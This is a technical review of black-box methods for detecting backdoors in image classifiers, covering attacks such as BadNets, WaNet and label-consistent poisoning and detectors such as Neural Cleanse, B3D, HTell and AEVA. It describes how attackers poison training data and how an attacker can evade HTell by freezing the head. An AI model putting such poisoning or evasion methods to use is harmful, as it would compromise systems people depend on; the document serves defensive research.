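# Black-box backdoor detection for neural networks with limited data: methods and their assumptions

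## Backdoors, and what a defender who can only query a model sees

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and can later activate by altering the input. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives the answer the attacker wants when the input contains a chosen alteration, called the trigger. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on deep networks in 2017, and much of the work since then concerns image classifiers, which take an image, return a probability for each class on a fixed list, and predict the most probable class. A trigger for an image classifier can be a sticker, a faint overlay, a slight warping of the image, or anything else the network can be trained to recognise. The class that the attacker wants triggered images to receive is called the target label.

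Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early example in *BadNets*. They built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier lost less than 1% in accuracy on signs without a sticker, so anyone who ran the usual check of measuring accuracy on held-out photographs would have accepted it.

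Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a clean network misclassifies them. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives two differences: an adversarial perturbation is specific to one image while a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, and a backdoor exists only if someone tampered with the model. The first difference is one of degree, since universal perturbations can fool a clean network on many images. A defender who searches a clean model for a pattern that forces some class will therefore usually find one, though it will be larger than a backdoor trigger.

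### How an attacker plants a backdoor

According to Gu and colleagues, a backdoored model can reach its user in two ways. A user without enough computing power may send the network's architecture and the training data to a provider and get trained weights back. A malicious provider must keep to the agreed architecture but can otherwise train as it likes, including by adding training samples, changing the learning rate or batch size, or setting the weights directly. Alternatively, the user may download a pre-trained model from a public repository and adapt it to a new task. The backdoor can survive this adaptation. After retraining on Swedish signs, their US sign classifier did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

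Most attackers in this literature poison the training data. For a patch trigger, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, write the altered image as

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the clean image, p is a pattern of the same size, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern replaces the image and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. For a 3×3 patch on a 32×32 image, the mask has nine ones and 1,015 zeros. The attacker applies the formula to a share of the training images, changes their labels to the target label, returns them to the training set and trains as usual. The relabelled images have only the patch in common, so learning to link the patch to the target label is an easy way to reduce the error on them.

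A backdoor attack can succeed with only a small share of the training data poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) reports that the BadNets attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, succeeded more than 99% of the time with 10% of the training images poisoned, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.17%. It also describes an attack on face recognition that needed about one poisoned image in ten thousand to succeed over 90% of the time.

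That overview divides attackers by their control over training. An attacker with full control trains the model. One with partial control can only slip material into somebody else's dataset, for instance by posting poisoned images online and waiting for a developer to collect them. More recent attacks don't alter the training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that edit model files, flip bits in a device's memory, or use pre-trained encoders that pass a backdoor on to every classifier built on them. A defender who only queries the finished model cannot tell which of these routes an attacker used and gains nothing from tools that clean training data.

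The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label ÷ all triggered test inputs

Papers compute attack success rate (ASR) in two ways. Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, while *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes them. With ten equally common classes, an ASR of 95% without these images becomes 95.5% with them, provided that the model still assigns them to the target class when the trigger is added. The gap is wider at low ASRs, where a pattern with no effect scores 0% if these images are excluded and about 10% if they are included. Most attacks aim for an ASR above 95%, so the choice seldom matters in practice.

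### The attack families

A BadNets patch follows the formula above, overwriting a small block of pixels, usually in a fixed place. A blended attack mixes the pattern in at reduced strength, so that each affected pixel becomes (1 − λ)·x + λ·p, with a λ such as 0.2. Xinyun Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with a pattern of black-framed glasses, which an attacker could also wear in front of a camera.

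Label-consistent poisoning (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) is more a way of planting a trigger than a type of trigger. The attacker poisons images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, because a person inspecting the dataset might notice a dog labeled "cat". The attacker first distorts these images with adversarial perturbations or a generative model to make the network rely on the trigger.

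*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as the trigger instead of a pattern. The attack draws random offsets on a coarse 4×4 grid, smooths them out over the whole image and shifts every pixel by a small amount, with the same warp for every image. In a human inspection test, people misjudged 28% of the WaNet images, clean and triggered together, compared with at most 7.7% for four older attacks. Ordinary poisoning with warped images produced networks that had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, which existing detectors could detect. Nguyen and Tran therefore assume that the attacker controls training, and they add a "noise mode". In training, 10% of images carry the true warp and the target label, while another 20% carry a randomly disturbed warp and keep their correct label, which trains the network to respond only to the true warp. No fixed mask and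 pattern can express such a trigger, because each pixel's new value depends on its neighbours in that image.

In LIRA (Doan et al., 2021), the attacker learns the trigger instead of making it by hand, training a generator of faint noise together with the classifier. Popovic and colleagues classify this as a learning-based trigger. Semantic triggers are natural attributes or accessories, such as glasses that the person in a photograph is actually wearing, so a defender's clean photographs may already contain one.

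The attacker also chooses which label a triggered image receives. In an all-to-one attack, triggered images from every class receive the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, each class is mapped to a different label, typically the next on the list, so a triggered 3 becomes a 4 and a triggered 4 becomes a 5. A source-specific attack affects only triggered images from one or a few chosen classes. All-to-one attacks are the most common in experiments, and several detectors work only against this type.

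### What the defender has to work with

A defender's access to a model has three possible levels. The table shows what the defender gets back at each level for one photograph of a stop sign. The numbers are invented.

| Access | What comes back | What the defender learns about a candidate trigger |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | All weights and internal activations, and the gradient of any output with respect to every pixel | In which direction to change each of its pixels |
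| Score | Stop 0.91, yield 0.05, and so on for every class | Whether a small change to it made the target label more probable |
| Label-only | Stop | Whether the prediction flipped |

A defender with white-box access can use gradients to guide the search. A defender who sees only the model's scores has to search by trial and error, but the scores show how much each change to the input affects the output. With label-only access, most trials return the same label as before, and the defender learns something only when a change moves an image across the boundary between two classes.

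Defenders also differ in how much clean data they have. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on the full training set but found that test images worked about as well. Popovic and colleagues assume the defender has only a few clean samples, which the untrusted supplier provides with the model. Some defenders have no clean data and must create their own images.

Some detectors also require the defender to train many small clean and backdoored networks, called shadow models, and learn from them what a backdoored model looks like. This takes computing power, a suitable dataset and a guess at which attacks to imitate. Popovic and colleagues rule out this approach for the defender they consider, a developer who has a single copy of a single model.

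Model-level detection checks before deployment whether a model contains a backdoor. Input-level detection runs alongside the deployed model and checks each incoming image for a trigger. An input-level test may have a real trigger to examine, whereas a model-level test must find one without an example. But an input-level test must be fast enough not to delay the system, and it can't detect a backdoor until an attacker uses the trigger. Popovic and colleagues argue that safety rules make this wait unacceptable for self-driving cars.

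Some defenders can only query a model. Dong and colleagues give the example of governments, hospitals and banks that buy face recognition, medical image analysis or risk assessment as a service. To protect its intellectual property, the vendor sells access only through an interface that takes an input and returns an answer. Their other example is an outside inspector who is hired by a client that lacks the skill to examine the model itself, and who gets only query access for privacy reasons. Popovic and colleagues add the developer who receives a model as a sealed executable. However, a person who downloads open weights from a repository has white-box access and no reason to give it up, except perhaps convenience.

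The label "black-box" on a method does not settle which level of access it needs. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, presented their method as the first black-box detector of backdoors, suitable for a third-party service with nothing beyond API access. By their account the defender needs to know the input size, the number of classes and the confidence scores. The method then runs in three steps:

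1. It reconstructs a stand-in for the missing training data by model inversion: starting from an arbitrary image, it changes the pixels by gradient descent until the suspect model assigns the image to a given class with high confidence.
2. It trains a second network, a generator, to produce a small trigger for any class on request, with the suspect model as the fixed judge of whether the trigger works.
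3. It compares the sizes of the generated triggers and flags any class whose trigger is unusually small.

Training the generator requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the generator's weights. By the chain rule, this depends on the gradient of the suspect model's output with respect to its input image, which an API that returns confidence scores does not provide. Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect black-box because trigger recovery uses no information about the model's internals. The defender never has to inspect a neuron, but the gradient calculation passes through all of them. Dong and colleagues also object that DeepInspect needs the white-box model, even though it does without clean data. A defender could instead estimate the gradient from many queries, as their own method, B3D, does.

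### Neural Cleanse and the search for a small trigger

DeepInspect and B3D both descend from Neural Cleanse, a white-box method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Neural Cleanse starts from the idea that moving every image into class A takes a large change in a clean model, because images of cats, ships and trucks all lie far from A in different directions. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger moves any image into the target class, so the change needed is no larger than the trigger. Attackers prefer small triggers because people notice big ones, so the target class should be much easier to reach than any other class.

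To measure this, the defender takes each class c in turn, treats it as the possible target label, and looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

Σ ℓ(c, f((1 − m)·x + m·p)) + λ·|m|

where the sum runs over the clean images x. The function f is the suspect model, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives class c a high probability. The term |m| adds up all the values in the mask (its L1 norm) and serves as the size of the trigger. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two aims, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the clean images to c. The mask may take any value between 0 and 1, since a strict choice between 0 and 1 would leave the optimiser no gradient to follow. The result is one reconstructed trigger per class, and the name for this kind of search is trigger inversion. A defender with score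 access could compute the value of the objective for any candidate. What that defender lacks is its gradient.

The search is slow when there are many classes. Wang and colleagues tested it on a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, where it took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card. A shortened version took 1.3 hours by stopping early and completing the search only for suspicious classes and a random sample of the others.

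A reconstructed trigger may differ from the one the attacker planted. On MNIST, the planted patch covered 16 pixels, and the recovered mask had size 12 and lay in the same corner. On two face recognisers that carried a different attack, the recovered triggers still worked, although they lay elsewhere in the image and were far smaller than the originals (311 against 3,481 in one model and 574 against 3,598 in the other). Any trigger with a high enough ASR is a functional trigger, whether or not anyone planted it, and finding one is enough to flag the model. Popovic and colleagues go further and treat a functional trigger as a vulnerability even if it arose by accident.

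### The median absolute deviation test

Neural Cleanse still has to decide how small is suspiciously small, and it does so with an outlier test based on the median absolute deviation (MAD). Suppose that the search on a ten-class model returned masks of the following invented sizes:

6, 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 51, 53, 55, 58

The median is 48.5. The distances from it, in the same order, are 42.5, 8.5, 6.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 9.5, and the median of these distances is 5.5. That is the MAD. Multiplying it by 1.4826 turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation, on the assumption that the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this estimate, so the smallest mask gets

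42.5 ÷ (1.4826 × 5.5) ≈ 5.2

The test flags a class if its mask is unusually small and its index exceeds 2. The class with a mask size of 6 is well above this threshold, while the next smallest mask, at 40, has an index of about 1. The test would therefore report a backdoor and identify the class with the smallest mask as the target label. Medians suit this test because one extreme value hardly changes them. If the test used the mean and standard deviation, the outlier would shift the mean towards itself and inflate the standard deviation, so it would score only about 2.6.

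In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all six clean models stayed below 2. They interpret the threshold as 95% confidence, which is doubtful because it assumes that mask sizes are normally distributed. If they were, the clean face recogniser, with 1,283 classes, should have had about 29 classes below the cut-off by chance, but it had none. The sizes evidently follow some other distribution, so the threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. Dong and colleagues found it unreliable when there are few classes, and added a cruder rule that flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median.

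The test also assumes that most classes are clean, because it uses the clean classes as its baseline. If the attacker plants several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target, that baseline starts to change. The next table continues the invented example by replacing the smallest remaining clean masks with infected ones of size 7, 8, 9 and so on, until all ten classes in the last row have masks between 6 and 15.

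| Infected classes | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 48.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 of 10 | 48.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| 4 of 10 | 48.5 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 5 of 10 | 30 | 22.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 of 10 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

When five of the ten classes are infected, the median mask size falls between the sizes for infected and clean classes. Every mask size is then far from the median, so the MAD is also large and no class stands out. When all ten classes are infected, all the masks are small, and an outlier test can't distinguish this from all the masks being large.

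On real models, detection fails with fewer infected classes than these numbers suggest, presumably because clean masks vary more in size. On GTSRB, a 43-class set of German traffic signs, Wang and colleagues found that detection became very difficult once more than 8 classes were infected. On MNIST the limit was 3 of 10. They consider such attacks unlikely, since more backdoors mean a greater risk of discovery, but three of the four models they tested could hold a separate trigger for every class with no loss of accuracy. Although the comparison between classes no longer worked, the search still recovered the right trigger for each infected class, so a suspicious defender could inspect the patterns by eye.

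A related weakness appears when one trigger leads to several labels. Chen and colleagues trained MNIST models to assign any digit with the trigger to a random class from a set of three, five or seven. Neural Cleanse missed all three models, while DeepInspect detected those with three and five classes. The comparison put Neural Cleanse at somewhat of a disadvantage because it had to use images from model inversion instead of the clean data it was designed for.

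All-to-all attacks defeat the method one step earlier, during the search for a trigger. The method searches for a single pattern that sends every clean image to class c, but the planted trigger sends only one class to c and the rest to other classes. The attacker's own trigger therefore doesn't satisfy the search for any c. Source-specific backdoors cause the same problem, and Wang and colleagues handle them by searching each pair of source and target class separately, which worked on MNIST but multiplies the computation by the number of classes. The method can also miss large patches because it assumes that a backdoor has a small mask. On GTSRB, when the trigger was a white square larger than 14×14 pixels in a 32×32 image, the target class did not stand out from the clean classes. WaNet's trigger has no mask, and a WaNet model trained with the noise mode passed as clean.

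## B3D: reconstructing a trigger from class probabilities

B3D, short for black-box backdoor detection, keeps the objective and the outlier test of Neural Cleanse but searches for the small trigger differently. Dong and colleagues assume score access. To compute the loss of a candidate trigger, the defender pastes it onto some clean images, queries the model with them and records the probability it assigns to c, the class under test. An image that gets a probability of 0.05 for c adds −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 to the loss, while one that gets 0.9 adds about 0.1. The size penalty λ·|m| requires no queries. A defender who saw only predicted labels could not compute this loss, and *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish B3D from AEVA, a detector that works from labels.

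The gradient is harder to get. B3D estimates it from 100 loss evaluations at each step of the search. Changing one value of the trigger at a time and recording how the loss responds would give a less noisy gradient, but a trigger for a 32×32 colour image has 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values, so each step would take over 4,000 evaluations.

### Searching over a distribution of triggers

B3D adjusts a probability distribution over triggers instead of a single trigger. The idea comes from Natural Evolution Strategies, a gradient-free optimisation method that Wierstra and colleagues described in 2014. Each mask value m is the result of a biased coin toss (a Bernoulli distribution), and each pattern value p comes from a Gaussian:

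m ~ Bernoulli(g(θm))

p = g(p′), where p′ ~ N(θp, σ²)

The function g(θ) = ½(tanh θ + 1) turns any real number into one between 0 and 1, so the search can move θm and θp freely without producing an impossible probability or colour. With θm = 0 a pixel is in the mask half the time, and with θm = 2 it is there 98% of the time. If F(m, p) stands for the Neural Cleanse loss of one trigger, B3D minimises the average loss over the triggers that the distribution produces:

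J(θm, θp) = E[F(m, p)]

Although each mask value is still 0 or 1, its probability g(θm) can change by any amount, and J changes smoothly with it.

To find the gradient for the mask, hold the pattern fixed and write π(m) for the probability of drawing the mask m. Then J is the sum of π(m)·F(m) over all possible masks. Only π depends on θm, and ∇π = π·∇log π, so

∇J = Σ F(m)·∇π(m) = Σ π(m)·F(m)·∇log π(m) = E[F(m)·∇log π(m)]

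This removes the need for the model's gradient. Only F(m) depends on the suspect model, and the defender can obtain it by querying. The term ∇log π(m) depends only on a distribution the defender chose.

For a single pixel, log π(m) = m·log g + (1 − m)·log(1 − g). Its derivative with respect to g is (m − g) ÷ (g(1 − g)), and the derivative of g with respect to θm is 2g(1 − g). The product of the two is 2(m − g). Averaging over k random masks gives the estimate

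∇J ≈ (1/k) Σ F(mⱼ)·2(mⱼ − g)

Take one pixel with g = 0.5 and four random masks, with invented losses:

| Pixel in the mask? | Loss F | 2(m − g) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.2 | +1 | 1.2 |
| Yes | 1.0 | +1 | 1.0 |
| No | 2.0 | −1 | −2.0 |
| No | 2.2 | −1 | −2.2 |

The products sum to −2.0, so the estimate is −0.5. The search moves against the gradient, which raises θm and makes the pixel more likely to be in the mask. This is the right direction, because the loss was about 1 lower with the pixel included. B3D passes the estimate to Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.05. Adam's first step is about as long as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so it would raise θm by about 0.05 and the pixel's probability from 0.50 to about 0.525.

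The even split between the draws makes the method look more accurate than it is. Suppose that three of the four masks had included the pixel, each with a loss of 1.1, and the fourth had left it out, with a loss of 2.1. The estimate would be (3.3 − 2.1) ÷ 4 = +0.3, which has the wrong sign. Because every loss is positive, each draw pushes the pixel away from the value it took, and the estimate reliably reflects the difference in loss only over many draws. A common remedy is to subtract the average loss first. The published algorithm doesn't do this and relies instead on using k = 50 draws. With 50 draws, the standard error in the example would be about 0.23, against a true gradient of −0.5. Estimates in a real search are noisier, because one pixel matters much less and the rest of the mask varies at the same time. Dong and colleagues warn that too small a k makes the optimisation unstable,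 but they found similar results for any k between 20 and 100.

The pattern gets its own 50 draws. B3D adds Gaussian noise ε to θp, scaled by σ = 0.1, and weights each noise value by the loss that results:

∇J ≈ (1/kσ) Σ F(g(θm), g(θp + σεⱼ))·εⱼ

If noise of +1 on a pixel gave a loss of 1.4 and noise of −1 gave a loss of 1.6, the gradient estimate would be (1.4 − 1.6) ÷ (2 × 0.1) = −1, so θp would rise. B3D uses the probabilities g(θm) as a soft mask when estimating the gradient for the pattern, and fixes the pattern at g(θp) when estimating the gradient for the mask.

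Dong and colleagues use Natural Evolution Strategies but omit its division of the gradient by the Fisher information. For a mask pixel, the Fisher information equals 4g(1 − g), which approaches zero as the search settles and g approaches 0 or 1. At g = 0.99 it is about 0.04, so dividing by it would make the gradient about 25 times larger when the mask should stop changing.

### What the search costs in queries

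Each step takes 50 loss evaluations for the mask and 50 for the pattern, and each evaluation runs a batch of images through the model. The total for a whole model is therefore

queries = 100 × batch size × steps × classes

Dong and colleagues say that they ran the search until convergence, but give neither the batch size nor the number of steps. They say that B3D follows the optimisation process of Neural Cleanse, for which Wang (2018) set a default batch of 32 images in *visualizer.py*. With that batch and a guess of 1,000 steps per class, a ten-class model takes 100 × 32 × 1,000 × 10 = 32 million queries, and a 43-class model about 138 million. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

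On the defender's own hardware, these queries are ordinary forward passes, though B3D needs 100 times as many as a gradient method with the same batch size and number of steps. Over a network, that many queries is a serious obstacle, since a service that answered 100 a second would need almost four days for the ten-class model. The commercial interfaces that motivate B3D also usually charge by the query, so the method is more plausible for an inspector whom the vendor lets run the sealed model at full speed.

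### Results on 572 models

Dong and colleagues trained all the models for their main experiments themselves, using the standard ResNet-18 network and inserting backdoors with the BadNets attack. For CIFAR-10 (32×32 photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), the triggers were patches of 1×1, 2×2 or 3×3 pixels with random colours and positions. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used a ten-class subset and three fixed patterns of 15×15 pixels on 224×224 images. They trained 50 clean and 150 backdoored models each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 43 clean and 129 backdoored models for GTSRB.

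The table compares B3D with two methods that use gradients, Neural Cleanse and its successor TABOR, which adds further penalty terms to the objective. It shows the share of models that each method correctly classified as clean or backdoored. B3D-SS is the version of B3D that uses synthetic images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (200 models) | GTSRB (172 models) | ImageNet subset (200 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
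| Neural Cleanse | 95.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| TABOR | 95.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| B3D | 97.5% | 100% | 96.0% |
| B3D-SS | 97.5% | 100% | 95.5% |

Working without gradients apparently did not reduce accuracy. However, three quarters of the models were backdoored, so a detector that flagged every model would have been 75% accurate.

B3D outperformed Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 because it raised fewer false alarms, flagging 2 of the 50 clean models while Neural Cleanse flagged 8. It missed 3 of the 150 backdoored models, and Neural Cleanse missed 2. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference in false alarms to the mask. Neural Cleanse allows any mask value between 0 and 1, so it can sometimes move inputs into a class with a faint mask spread over a large area. Such a mask has a small total size but doesn't resemble a planted patch. B3D draws masks of zeros and ones, and its search tends to end with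 values close to one or the other.

In one clean model that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged, the ten masks had sizes from 20.5 to 44.8, with a median of 35.6. The smallest had an anomaly index of about 4.3, well over the threshold of 2. The masks that Neural Cleanse recovered from models with a real 3×3 trigger averaged only 2.3 in size, so absolute size would have distinguished them from the clean model's masks.

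False alarms would matter more outside the laboratory, where most models are presumably clean. If one model in a hundred were backdoored, B3D's error rates on CIFAR-10 would produce about four false alarms for every backdoor it found. This projection rests on only two errors in 50 models, but the accuracy figure does not reflect the problem at all.

### Four outcomes behind one accuracy figure

A detector of this type reports which classes look infected as well as whether the model does. Dong and colleagues sort the results into four cases:

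| Case | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| I | – | Flags the true target and no other class |
| II | – | Flags the true target and at least one uninfected class |
| III | Flags some class | Flags only uninfected classes |
| IV | Flags nothing, correctly | Flags nothing, and misses the backdoor |

The accuracy figures count a backdoored model as a success even if the detector also flags uninfected classes. This matters most on GTSRB, where B3D flagged only the true target class in 10 of the 43 models with 1×1 triggers and flagged additional classes in the other 33. All 43 count as successes in the 100% accuracy figure. Neural Cleanse flagged additional classes in 29 of the same models, so the problem is not specific to gradient-free search.

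When the detector must name the true target class and no other, B3D and Neural Cleanse both drop to 89% on CIFAR-10, and B3D loses its lead. On GTSRB, B3D drops to 66% and Neural Cleanse to 72%. On the ImageNet subset, both drop from 96.0% to 95.5%.

The extra flags may not be mistakes, however. B3D flagged no class in any of the 43 clean GTSRB models, so something in the poisoned models produces the extra flags. Dong and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 model in which B3D had flagged class 9 as well as class 0, the planted target, and concluded that the model really had two backdoors. In their view, poisoning the data for one class also disturbs others. A defender who wants to keep the model and refuse triggered inputs needs to know the true target, but one who only has to accept or reject the model does not.

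The triggers B3D recovers work, but they often look unlike the planted ones. For 3×3 patches on CIFAR-10, which cover nine pixels, B3D's masks had an average size of 3.5, and the recovered triggers still caused the models to classify 98.9% of images as the target class. On ImageNet, where a patch covers 225 pixels, the average size was between 23 and 86, depending on the pattern. In five CIFAR-10 models with one-pixel triggers, Dong and colleagues moved the trigger to every position in the image and found many places where it worked. These models had learned to respond to more than the planted trigger, so the search can find a different trigger that also works.

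### How limited the data is

In the paper's title, "limited data" means that the defender has no access to the poisoned training data. The main experiments still gave B3D the complete clean test set each time, which was 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 (about 1,000 per class), 12,630 for GTSRB (about 290 per class) and 500 for the ImageNet subset (about 50 per class). For comparison, *AEVA* (2021) assumes 40 clean images per class.

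B3D may well work with far fewer images. Each step uses only a small random batch, and 50 images per class sufficed on ImageNet. But Dong and colleagues did not vary the number of images on any dataset, and with very few, the search might find a pattern that fools the model on those images and hardly any others. Popovic and colleagues list B3D among the methods that satisfy their data-limited condition. Its inputs do satisfy it in principle, but its reported accuracy was measured with much more data than the few clean samples they describe.

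B3D-SS runs the same search on synthetic images that the defender makes, so it needs no clean images. The synthetic images don't have to be recognizable to a person, but the attacker's trigger must still make the model assign them to the target class, and few other small patterns should have that effect.

The synthetic images must also be spread over all the classes. If the model already assigns 95% of them to "truck", a trigger for "truck" only has to change the remaining 5%, so the search returns a tiny mask and the outlier test reports a backdoor in a clean model. To prevent this, B3D-SS starts with the same number of random images for each class c and adjusts every image until the model assigns it to c. It estimates the gradient for an image in the same way as for the pattern, by adding noise and weighting the noise by the loss. With 50 noise samples per image, adjusting 1,000 images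 once adds 50,000 queries.

Dong and colleagues started from uniform random noise and made 100 images per class, for a total of 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 4,300 for GTSRB. Accuracy matched that of B3D with real images, although the recovered triggers were sometimes larger. For one-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, the average mask size was 3.7, compared with 0.8 when B3D used real images.

Random noise did not work for ImageNet, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the higher dimension of its images. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. They instead used 1,000 images from BigGAN, a neural network that generates realistic photographs. This weakens the claim that the method needs no data, because somebody had to train the generator on a large collection of real photographs. Such generators are easy to obtain for ordinary objects, but a hospital with a suspect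 model for an unusual type of scan might not find one.

### Other attacks and several backdoors at once

All the attacks in the main experiments used small patches and a single target label, as the objective assumes. Popovic and colleagues describe B3D as focused on these attacks. Since B3D has the same objective as Neural Cleanse, it should also be weak against large patches and all-to-all attacks.

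Dong and colleagues tested two other attacks in their appendix, with 50 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each. B3D detected all 50 models with a blended trigger and 47 of the 50 with label-consistent poisoning, the same as Neural Cleanse. B3D-SS detected every model in both groups. The blended trigger was a 3×3 pattern mixed in at a strength of 0.2, so the test shows that B3D can find a small, faint patch, but an overlay across the whole image would be much harder. Label-consistent poisoning can plant any kind of trigger, so success against it is little evidence that B3D can detect other attack families.

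Changing the architecture had a modest effect. On 200 CIFAR-10 models built on VGG-16, an older architecture, Dong and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 97.0% for B3D and 98.5% for Neural Cleanse. These figures match their detailed counts only if a backdoored model counts as detected even when the method flags only uninfected classes. If the true target must be among the flagged classes, the accuracies are 95.0% and 97.0%.

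Dong and colleagues used one model for each test of multiple backdoors. In a model with separate triggers for classes 0 and 1, B3D found both. In a model with two triggers for class 0, it flagged the class but reconstructed only one trigger. B3D's search returns one trigger per class, so it cannot recover both, and Dong and colleagues suggest that it finds whichever is easier to find. B3D still correctly identifies the model as backdoored, but a defender who filters inputs for the recovered trigger might let the other one through.

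### Probing the last layers with random vectors

In the more recent *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) avoid both the images and the search. They divide a classifier into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features (512 in a ResNet-18), and a head, the last layer or layers, which turns the features into class scores. They argue that planting a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class, whatever the trigger looks like. Random feature vectors should therefore land in that region unusually often.

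Their detector, HTell, has three steps:

1. It sends 32 images of random noise through the backbone to learn the rough range of the features, which determines whether to draw the random vectors from a uniform or a Gaussian distribution.
2. It feeds a set of random vectors straight into the head and, for most architectures, averages the probability that each class receives.
3. It flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold, and names that class as the target.

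HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, across four image datasets and many types of attack. It took 12.69 milliseconds per model. For all-to-all attacks, which B3D's objective cannot represent, Yu and colleagues compare a model's whole profile of class averages with that of known clean models. This variant detected 693 of 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones.

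Unlike B3D, HTell needs shadow models and training data to build them, although the test itself uses no images. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to set the threshold and the other choices for each architecture.

The defender must also be able to feed features directly into the network's head. Yu and colleagues describe this as querying the head as an oracle, without its parameters or gradients. But a user can't enter 512 features through an image interface or a sealed executable. In practice, someone who can separate the head from the backbone usually has the model file, and therefore white-box access. HTell suits a repository that screens thousands of downloadable models much better than a bank that rents a face recognition service.

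An attacker who knows about HTell can also evade it by training a clean model, freezing its head, and planting the backdoor only in the backbone. Detection then fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, while the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. When Yu and colleagues inserted the random vectors one block earlier, detection recovered to 92.1% and 89.3%. They did not test an attacker who also freezes that block.

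## AEVA: detection from predicted labels alone

B3D needs the probability of the class under test, but many deployed models return only a label. Guo, Li and Liu designed AEVA (adversarial extreme value analysis) for such models, running inside a device or behind a cloud service, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022. They assume that the defender sees only predicted labels and has 40 clean images of each class. The attacker may poison any amount of training data, but makes the model assign every triggered image to one target label.

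Forty images per class is a small amount of data only when there are few classes. The total is 400 images for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but 4,000 for CIFAR-100, which has 100, and 8,000 for TinyImageNet, which has 200.

### Why trigger inversion fails without probabilities

Trigger inversion improves a candidate trigger in small steps, and after each step the defender has to know whether the change helped. For example, a defender might paste a random 4×4 patch onto 400 images to see whether the model then predicts "truck". If the model returns scores, a slightly better patch might raise the average probability of "truck" from 0.020 to 0.023. If it returns only labels, the number of images that change to "truck" is zero both before and after the improvement. The count stays at zero for almost every patch, so the defender can't tell which changes improve the trigger.

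A label is informative only near a decision boundary. If an image lies on the boundary between "ship" and "truck", tiny changes can flip its label, and the changes that do so reveal the direction of "truck". It is easy to put a single image on the boundary, but a trigger has to work on all images, and each lies at a different distance from the boundary. A candidate trigger that brings one ship to the boundary therefore leaves most others far from it. Instead of searching for a shared trigger, AEVA, by Guo, Li and Liu, computes a separate adversarial perturbation for each image and checks the perturbation's shape for signs of a trigger.

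### From a trigger to an adversarial perturbation

The justification starts by rewriting the formula for a patch trigger:

(1 − m)·x + m·p = x + μ − m·x, where μ = m·p

The left side replaces pixels of the image, while x + μ adds the trigger on top of them. The two differ by m·x. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the difference adds up to at most |m|, or 16 for a 4×4 patch on a greyscale image. If C is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a pixel, then

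loss with the trigger pasted in ≤ loss with the trigger added + C·|m|

For a mask of zeros and ones, |m| is the number of pixels that μ changes. (This requires that the trigger contain no black pixels, since a black pixel has value 0 and disappears from μ.) A perturbation that changes few pixels and moves the images into class c therefore guarantees a trigger with a low loss. Minimising a count of pixels is intractable, so Guo, Li and Liu substitute the sum of absolute values and arrive at

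minimise Σ ℓ(c, f(x + μ)) + λ·|μ|

This is the usual objective for an adversarial perturbation, with a penalty on size.

The bound is weaker than it appears because C, the steepest slope of the loss, may be very large in a backdoored model, where a few pixels decide the class. The objective also sums over images that share one μ, but the published algorithm solves it for one image at a time, and a perturbation that works on one image may not work as a trigger on the others. The bound gives a reason to examine adversarial perturbations, but the detector works only if backdoored models produce perturbations with a recognisable shape.

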